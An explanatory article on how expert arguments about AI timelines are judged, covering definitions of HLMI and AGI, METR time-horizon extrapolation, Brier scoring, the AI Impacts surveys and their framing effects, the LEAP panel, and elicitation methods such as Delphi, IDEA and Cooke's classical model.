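# How expert arguments about AI timelines are evaluated

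## What a timeline argument claims and how it can be judged

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Current estimates run from the next few years to the 2050s and beyond. Only part of that spread comes from people using the same words for different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the American policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

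A timeline argument is a chain of premises and numbers that leads to a date, or to probabilities spread over many dates. Large decisions sometimes rest on one. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that this belief was important to how highly the organisation would rank AI risk among its causes. He also admitted that he based it on a large number of undocumented conversations. The organisation could not wait until 2036, when the 20 years end, to judge whether this was a good basis for making grants.

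Open Philanthropy's staff later wrote much longer arguments, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI model that can do the hardest human work. Open Philanthropy has no institutional view on AI, and its staff often disagree, so each report has to be judged on its own arguments.

### What the dates refer to

Karnofsky defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. They could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time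 jobs or more than half of its wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. He meant the term to be looser than the alternatives, so a system that greatly speeds up science could qualify even if it does little else well.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Other forecasters require more or less of a system, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

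AI Impacts (2024), a research group that has polled published AI researchers at intervals since 2016, asks them to forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The definition of full automation of labour is nearly the same, but it requires that machines could be built to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecast for full automation was 69 years later than their forecast for HLMI, although one would expect similar dates because occupations consist of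 tasks. Grace and colleagues could not establish why. The gap was still 56 years in the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The abbreviation HLMI also covers easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey, the one Karnofsky found most useful, asked about AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply.

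Even specialists mix these up. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly excludes, and at one point they explain the 69-year gap using the older survey's definition of HLMI. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the authors mention conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct in the drafts.)

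### Capability, deployment and social change

The same RAND review distinguishes three stages, which helps avoid this kind of confusion. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states at a significant scale. AI researchers typically forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both of whom may be correct.

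Suppose a laboratory builds such a system in 2030, but regulators take years to approve its uses, firms take longer to reorganise around it, and employment figures barely move before 2045. Both forecasts would have come true. A 15-year lag would not be unusual historically. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Electrification might still be a poor guide to AI, since software spreads much faster than motors did (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and very capable systems might help with their own deployment.

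Finding out whether the researcher and the economist disagree requires asking each about the other's stage. If the economist also expects the laboratory system around 2030, they don't disagree unless the researcher expects mass unemployment by 2033. In that case, they disagree about how fast firms adopt a capability once it exists. Forecasters call this kind of question a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's conclusion.

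Definitions of transformative AI refer to different stages. Karnofsky's rough definition requires a transition in society, while his wage test requires only that AI systems be able to do the work. Open Philanthropy has also used a point in between. A footnote to its explanation of the term defines its forecast as being about when developments in AI will have more or less "locked in" the impact, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been guaranteed by 1810 although most of it came later. Someone who reads "transformative AI by 2040" as a forecast about the economy of 2040 could therefore be wrong by decades about when the impact is expected.

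### The parts of an argument

One timeline argument relies on the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues argued that it had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that if this continues, agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. They added that if a recent acceleration persists, agents could do so by late 2026 or early 2027.

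The target is an agent that can do a week-long project. A target is clear if two people who disagree could settle in advance what would count as reaching it. This one is not fully clear, because a week might mean 40 working hours or 168 hours on the clock. Many employers would also not say that an agent can do the job if it succeeds only 50% of the time.

The argument's premises must also be true. One is that the horizon has grown at the stated rate, which anyone can check against METR's data. Another is that growth will continue, for which past growth is evidence but not proof. A third is that METR's test tasks resemble the projects people care about, and there is some reason to doubt this. In a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up by 20%. The result is weak evidence about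 later tools, but it shows that good test results may not carry over to real work.

The parameters are the numbers that go into the calculation. Call the current horizon *h*, the horizon the target requires *H*, and the doubling time *d*. The wait is then

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*).

In December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. A 40-hour week is eight times as long, so the agents need three more doublings. At seven months each that takes 21 months and ends in September 2027. The test for parameters is sensitivity analysis, which means changing them to see how far the answer moves:

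| Change | Wait from December 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (five hours now, 40 hours needed, seven-month doubling) | 21 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of four months | 12 months | December 2026 |
| Doubling time of 12 months | 36 months | December 2028 |
| True current horizon only half of METR's estimate | 28 months | April 2028 |
| A week means 168 hours | about 35 months | late 2028 |

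A critic should probably focus on the doubling time, because an error of a factor of two there doubles or halves the whole predicted wait. An error of the same size in METR's measurement shifts the predicted date by one doubling, or seven months.

The next thing to judge is the inference, which is valid if the conclusion would follow from true premises. The arithmetic above passes this test. But people often add that agents with week-long horizons could automate AI research, and that each advance would then speed up the next. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has developed this argument in the most detail. Someone who accepts every number in the table could still reject this further step, because it needs premises of its own, such as that research can be divided into week-long tasks and that a shortage of hardware or good ideas would not hold it up.

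The last part of a timeline argument is its output. Sarma and colleagues give two ranges of dates without probabilities, so nobody could score this version of the argument. A forecaster who wanted a score would have to assign probabilities to the ranges.

### Probabilities and scores

A probability distribution over arrival dates assigns a chance to each possible date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a doubling time of four months, 50% to seven months and 20% to twelve months (these weights are invented), and is sure of everything else. Using the table, the forecaster then gets a 30% chance of arrival in December 2026, 50% in September 2027 and 20% in December 2028. The median is the date by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, here September 2027.

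Medians are easy to quote but leave out most of the forecast. The aggregate forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a government planning for bad cases would care more about the earlier year. "Median" can also refer to the middle person in a ranked group. If "the median expert says 2040", half of the group gave later dates, but we don't know how unsure any of them was.

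Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred questions, about seventy of the events should occur. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since someone who knows that three in ten startups fail can say 30% for every startup and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. The Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over *N* questions:

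Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, the same forecasts score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the true probability, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. If the real chance is 60%, someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while someone who says 10% can expect a worse score of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. But the second forecaster will still score better on a single question like this 40% of the time, so it takes many questions for skill to outweigh luck.

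The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes from its expert panel, which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and forecasters with strong records. Superforecasters are generalists who had top results in past forecasting tournaments.

### Why the outcome cannot yet serve as the test

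Timeline arguments about AGI cannot yet be judged by waiting to see what happens, because there is not yet an outcome that everyone accepts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists, and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. The sample is small, but the respondents were given a definition of AGI (a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human) and still disagreed about whether it existed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model Astra might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026).

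Even if people agreed on whether transformative AI had arrived, it would still be hard to judge a single forecast of it. If we treat Karnofsky's forecast as exactly 10%, he scores 0.81 if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 0.01 if it does not, but neither score shows whether 10% was the right thing to believe in 2016. AGI arrives at most once, so there will never be many such cases to average. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on whether a model will pass some test next year does not guarantee good calibration on vague questions decades out.

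A correct date can also come from a bad argument. Suppose the true values in the earlier example are a five-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, which puts the target in December 2026. An analyst who wrongly believes the horizon is 14 hours and the doubling time eight months will also arrive at December 2026, because the two mistakes cancel. Anyone who scored only the date would trust this analyst next time, when the mistakes might not cancel. A good argument can also lead to a wrong date. A careful forecaster who gives 80% to arrival by the end of 2027 should expect such forecasts to fail one time in five, and a war that cuts off the supply of chips could delay arrival without exposing any flaw in the reasoning about trends. Forecasts also influence the events they predict. Governments alarmed by a forecast might slow development and so make it wrong, or investors excited by one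 might provide the money that makes it right.

For now, people who rely on these arguments have to judge the parts, and how closely they need to look depends on the decision. Karnofsky needed to know whether the chance within 20 years was big enough to justify a major programme, rather than a median year, so an argument too imprecise to separate 15% from 40% might have been good enough. A labour ministry deciding when to expand retraining needs an employment forecast, and a date for the first capable system in a laboratory is of limited use to it. Sarma and colleagues add that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Their complaint applies to most published timelines.

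## Surveys that ask experts for dates

The most direct way to use expert opinion on timelines is to ask many experts for a date and combine the answers. Researchers have done this for over fifty years. In a survey Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Baobao Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress*. These surveys collect the conclusions of timeline arguments without the premises. Some respondents may have no argument, only a number they come up with when asked.

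### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions. In 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 researchers. Of the 18,459 whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent could claim $50 for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. The team offered this payment to everyone after a small paid pilot group replied at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid group.

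Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions and is randomly assigned one of two forms of the timing questions. Half say in how many years they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms produce three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent.

The analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers to get a full forecast. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, in which the cumulative probability starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine each curve, and a program searches for the pair that brings the curve closest to the person's answers.

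Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 45. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 12 years comes close:

*P*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/12) × e^(−*t*/12)

At 6, 20 and 45 years it gives 9%, 50% and 89%. It also gives a probability for years that nobody asked about, such as 20% within ten years. Now add a sceptical colleague who says 25, 85 and 200 years for the same three probabilities, which a curve with shape 2 and a scale of 50 years fits well. AI Impacts combines people by averaging their probabilities for each year:

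| Years after the survey | Researcher | Sceptical colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 38 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 65% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% after 38 years, whereas the midpoint of the two people's medians is about 52 years. It reaches 10% in under ten years, although the colleague thinks HLMI that soon is very unlikely. The 2023 survey's aggregate works the same way. A minority who expected HLMI very soon could have produced much of its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so the typical researcher did not necessarily give 10%.

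Other ways of combining the curves are defensible. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale across respondents, partly to reduce the influence of extreme answers. This made the combined curve steeper but hardly changed the year in which it reached 50%. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He rated the effect of switching to medians as high but had very low confidence that it would be an improvement. Replacing the gamma with more flexible curves made a minimal difference. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.

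### The results since 2016

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some sources give 2059 for the 2022 survey because AI Impacts used that year when it first announced the findings in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). The latest figures come from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, that 2,052 replied (10%), and that 1,580 remained after the analysts removed people invited by mistake. No respondent had seen a model released in 2025 or 2026, so 2042 is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

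The HLMI date moved most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, probably because expert opinion really changed. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but authors from the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as the full sample, and a statistical test on the fixed-probabilities answers suggests the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may well be the reason, but AI Impacts' only evidence for this is the timing.

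The forecasts for particular tasks make it harder to believe that respondents dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by thinking about which tasks were hard and when AI would manage each one. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do specific things, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, these dates moved earlier by an average of one year, while the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later, even though HLMI had moved 14 years earlier over the same period. If respondents had worked out the HLMI date task by task, one would expect the two sets of forecasts to move more or less together.

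Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2019. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at two machine learning conferences and got a 20% response rate, but only 296 people gave usable forecasts. Together, these respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2060, with HLMI defined as covering over 90% of economically relevant tasks. When the researchers reanalysed the 2016 answers in the same way, the 50% date was 2058, even though the 2016 definition was much harder to meet because it covered every task. The easier target should have had the earlier date. Different people answered the two surveys, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that respondents were reacting more to the general idea of human-level AI than to its definition.

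They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. That group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of how people revise their views.

### Near-equal questions with different answers

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation, which should arrive at about the same time, is the best evidence of how reliable these dates are. In 2023 the combined date for HLMI was even earlier than the dates when the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher could be automated, although HLMI is defined as covering "every task", which includes all the work in both jobs.

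Because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, the gap must come from differences in the questions rather than in the people asked. Grace and colleagues mention two differences apart from the definitions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before respondents estimate a date for full automation, they estimate dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for an occupation they name as likely to be among the last automated.

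The run of occupations seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just put the automation of surgeons in 2060, and of some harder job in 2090, can hardly say 2047 for everything. The HLMI question comes without any such preparation, and a respondent can answer it from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. If this is right, the later date has had a little more thought behind it, though it could still be too late, because each answer in the sequence pushes the next one back. (The occupations that people most often named as the last to go were in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own.)

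AI Impacts also estimates a date in a third way. It asks respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield has covered since they joined it, then extends that rate in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. This is weak support for the HLMI date, since a subfield like speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

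The form of the timing question also affects the answers. In 2023, people asked when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked for its probability by fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away. The 17-year difference is a little more than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for framing effects within one definition. A gap in the same direction appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, and there is no obvious reason to think that the truth lies between them.

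AI Impacts openly acknowledges that its survey's dates depend on how the questions are framed. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists inconsistency across framings first among its serious weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and the team keeps every framing in each new round so that readers can see the effect. When it announced the 2022 results, AI Impacts wrote that its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "biasedly" left out the full-automation answers. But news stories usually have room for only one date, nearly always the HLMI one. A reader who sees only "2047" gets the impression that experts agree on that date, when a different questionnaire would have produced one decades later.

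The change in answers between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves. If the wording pushes answers earlier, it probably does so by a similar amount in every round. Both measures fell sharply between 2022 and 2023 and again in 2024, so it is reasonable to conclude that AI researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but much less reasonable to plan around 2042.

### Who answers

Early surveys had a more basic problem with who was sampled. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, which Karnofsky found the most useful in 2016, combined several groups and got a median date of 2040. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group had the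 highest response rate, and the AGI groups also gave the shortest timelines. People who choose to work on general AI presumably tend to think it is achievable, so a survey that draws heavily on them will get early dates.

AI Impacts avoids this by writing to everyone who published at its chosen venues, but the people who reply may not be representative. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The reader was not reassured by the fact that expert surveys usually have low response rates. This seems right, because a sample can be skewed even when its response rate is normal.

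Grace has better replies than that. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that questions about risk were coming. Some 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit in disapproval. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't make up much of the sample. Her most persuasive check compares respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines with everyone else. Both groups gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, though this comparison doesn't cover their forecasts of dates.

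The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, but citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. They made up about 39% of the people whose HLMI forecasts and region are known. If everyone had replied, that share would have been around 46% and the combined date about a year earlier, a much smaller change than those caused by wording.

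Still, these checks can only correct for characteristics that someone can look up. Two researchers with the same job, region and citation count may hold opposite views on AI, and one may ignore the email because of those views. As Grace suggests, AI Impacts could test this by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different dates.

The 2024 sample probably also under-represents staff at the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies have published less and less at these conferences, as Portfolio notes. Some leaders of those companies expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Including more of their staff would probably make the survey's result earlier, but it is hard to say whether the result would be more accurate. People at these companies know more than most academics about unreleased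 systems, but they also have a commercial interest in short timelines.

Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to the influence of effective altruists on the AI agenda. Grace answers that she has little incentive to please funders because money for this work is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Funding seems a minor worry compared with the framing effects, which AI Impacts found and published itself.

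Answers can shift even further in polls with looser recruitment. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech describes, two-thirds of the researchers said that AGI already existed or would exist within five years. They answered almost two years after AI Impacts' latest respondents, were asked about an easier target, and ticked a box instead of giving probabilities. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and a sample of 103 is too small to separate their effects.

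### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) deals with some of these problems by surveying a standing group of experts and superforecasters. The institute also surveys the general public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why, so panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Because the same people answer each wave of questions, on subjects from robotics to geopolitics, the institute can also track how they change their minds, which AI Impacts can't do with a fresh sample each time.

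The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about AGI. Under the institute's demanding standard, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AGI counts as achieved when most panelists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

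The similarity between AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2050 is less informative than it looks. The panel's date is conditional on AGI arriving at all. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the year in which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.) AI Impacts' date has no such condition, because the gamma curve assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually. The panel's target is easier in one respect, since it leaves out physical work, and harder in others, since it sets a higher bar for quality and requires that AGI exist rather than be feasible. The panel also includes economists and professional forecasters.

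Poor wording can still cause problems when a survey uses a standing panel. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. It then mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose one panelist is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case and that half the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is an even chance that everyone will choose it or that nobody will. Both answer 50%, but only the second means that rapid progress has a 50% chance. The institute revised its report. A commenter on the same post complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which could lead panelists to treat fast progress as normal.

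The panel's nearer forecasts let readers check its members' accuracy before AGI arrives, which a survey about HLMI does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* already suggests that the median expert has underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### What the answers reveal about reasons

Suppose two researchers both answer 2042. One has extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, then added some years for chip shortages. The other thinks current methods will never be enough and is guessing when someone will find a new one. If the trend slows next year, the first researcher should move to a later date, but the second has no reason to change their answer. A survey that records only the date hides this difference, so readers can't use it to decide how to react to next year's news.

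AI Impacts asks a few questions that come closer to asking experts for their reasons. In one, it presents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asks how likely this is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is a rare case of many experts grading an argument, but their answers don't show which step they doubt. Someone may accept the feedback loop but think five years is too short, or may think that experiments and hardware would slow it down.

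Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect misunderstandings, which makes the result less useful for evaluating models based on computing power.

Most respondents may not have much of an argument to report. Only a small share had thought a great deal about HLMI's timing. Only 10% believed that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about it, and 44% said "not much", yet their forecasts range from a few years to more than a century. People who had compared reasons with their colleagues would presumably have noticed how much they disagreed. Grace treats the forecasts as rough estimates and argues that they are still better than policymakers' unstated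 guesses. This is a fair defence of asking AI researchers, but it gives no reason to prefer their average to a good argument for a different date.

Even one well-chosen multiple-choice question can help. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and two-thirds said that AGI already exists or is at most five years away, so at least 18% of the sample must have held both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon, or may think that it has already happened. The obvious next step would be to ask them which.

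LEAP's written rationales make that kind of follow-up possible, because a reader can look for the premise on which people with early and late dates disagree. But a panelist may choose a number first and justify it afterwards, and panelists don't have to answer the best objection to their reasoning unless the organisers circulate the rationales and ask for revised forecasts, as in a Delphi survey.

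## Elicitation that asks for reasons and weights the answers

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for forecasting, lets experts react to each other's reasons without meeting. An organiser asks each expert the same questions separately, and each replies with an estimate and reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. If they still disagree after a few rounds, the organiser can average their final estimates.

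Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2032 because the time horizon of AI agents keeps doubling, and another expects it in 2060 because she predicts a shortage of chips. By the second round, each has read the other's reason. The first expert may look up figures on chip production and move the forecast to 2036, or explain why a shortage wouldn't matter. Either way, the organiser learns that chips are a crux for these two.

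When experts answer anonymously, a famous professor's guess carries no more authority than a doctoral student's. But an expert who sees that most of the others said 2040 may still move towards that date to avoid being the outlier. The final range then narrows although nobody has learned anything new. Colson and Cooke (2018) warn in *Expert Elicitation* that methods based on interaction between experts can fail to overcome group dynamics.

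The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that doesn't aim for agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the steps. Each expert first studies the background material alone, estimates every number in the model and records the reasons. The organisers identify the numbers on which the experts differ most, and the group discusses them. Each expert then gets a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates.

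*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to estimate how much a language model would help a criminal group produce malware. It says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. This kind of discussion should also suit timeline arguments, since people who disagree about AGI often mean different things by it.

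Under IDEA, experts give four answers for each number: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For the doubling time of AI time horizons, someone might answer three months, 14 months, six months and 70%. More commonly, experts give a range for a confidence level set in advance, such as 90%, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the four-part question because the protocol's developers report that it reduces this kind of error. The method is also a lot of work, with a single model of ransomware attacks requiring 50 best guesses from each expert, all with ranges and written reasons.

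*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a team that helped develop the IDEA protocol, reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. This is encouraging for timelines, because the experts were judging whether a piece of reasoning would hold up. But a replication can test their predictions fairly soon, and most timeline arguments have no such check.

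### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, uses test questions to find out which experts are good at estimating, a step that Delphi and IDEA don't require. Experts answer target questions, whose answers the organiser wants to know, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser already has or will soon have. For every question, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. The range from low to high should therefore contain the truth 90% of the time.

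The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. As Colson and Cooke illustrate, if three of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, that probability is 0.07, and with five misses it is 0.002. (The full score also uses the medians, so it penalises someone who always guesses too high.) The information score *I* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution over the values that the panel considered possible. Expert *i* then gets the weight

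*w*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ*I*ᵢ / Σ*C*ⱼ*I*ⱼ, if *C*ᵢ is at least as high as a cutoff, and otherwise 0,

where the sum covers everyone who reaches the cutoff. The analysts normally choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. The invented example below simply sets it at 0.05 and counts only misses. The last column is each expert's answer to the target question, the chance of AGI by 2035.

| Expert | Misses out of ten | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* | Weight | AGI by 2035 |
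|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% | 10% |
| Ben | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% | 30% |
| Chen | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 0 | 80% |

With equal weights, the panel's answer is 40%. With Cooke's weights, it is 0.82 × 10% + 0.18 × 30%, or about 14%. Chen's ranges are the narrowest, but that can't make up for missing half of the answers. In real studies, information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so calibration nearly always determines the weights.

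The example also shows that a few answers can change the weights a lot. If Ana had missed two more questions, her weight would have fallen to a third and the panel's answer would have risen to 23%, without anyone changing their mind about AGI.

### Whether the weights help

Early tests of the method were too favourable to it. The performance-weighted forecast outscored the equally weighted one in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague judged the forecasts by the method's own score, on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

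A fairer test computes the weights from some questions and scores the forecasts on others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, did this for 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. For a study with ten calibration questions, they computed the weights from eight, scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted forecasts on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weighting scored higher in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting.

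They also checked whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each study, they created 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the answers among the experts. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at expressing their uncertainty. Most are bad at it, since only 133 of the 516 had calibration scores above 0.05.

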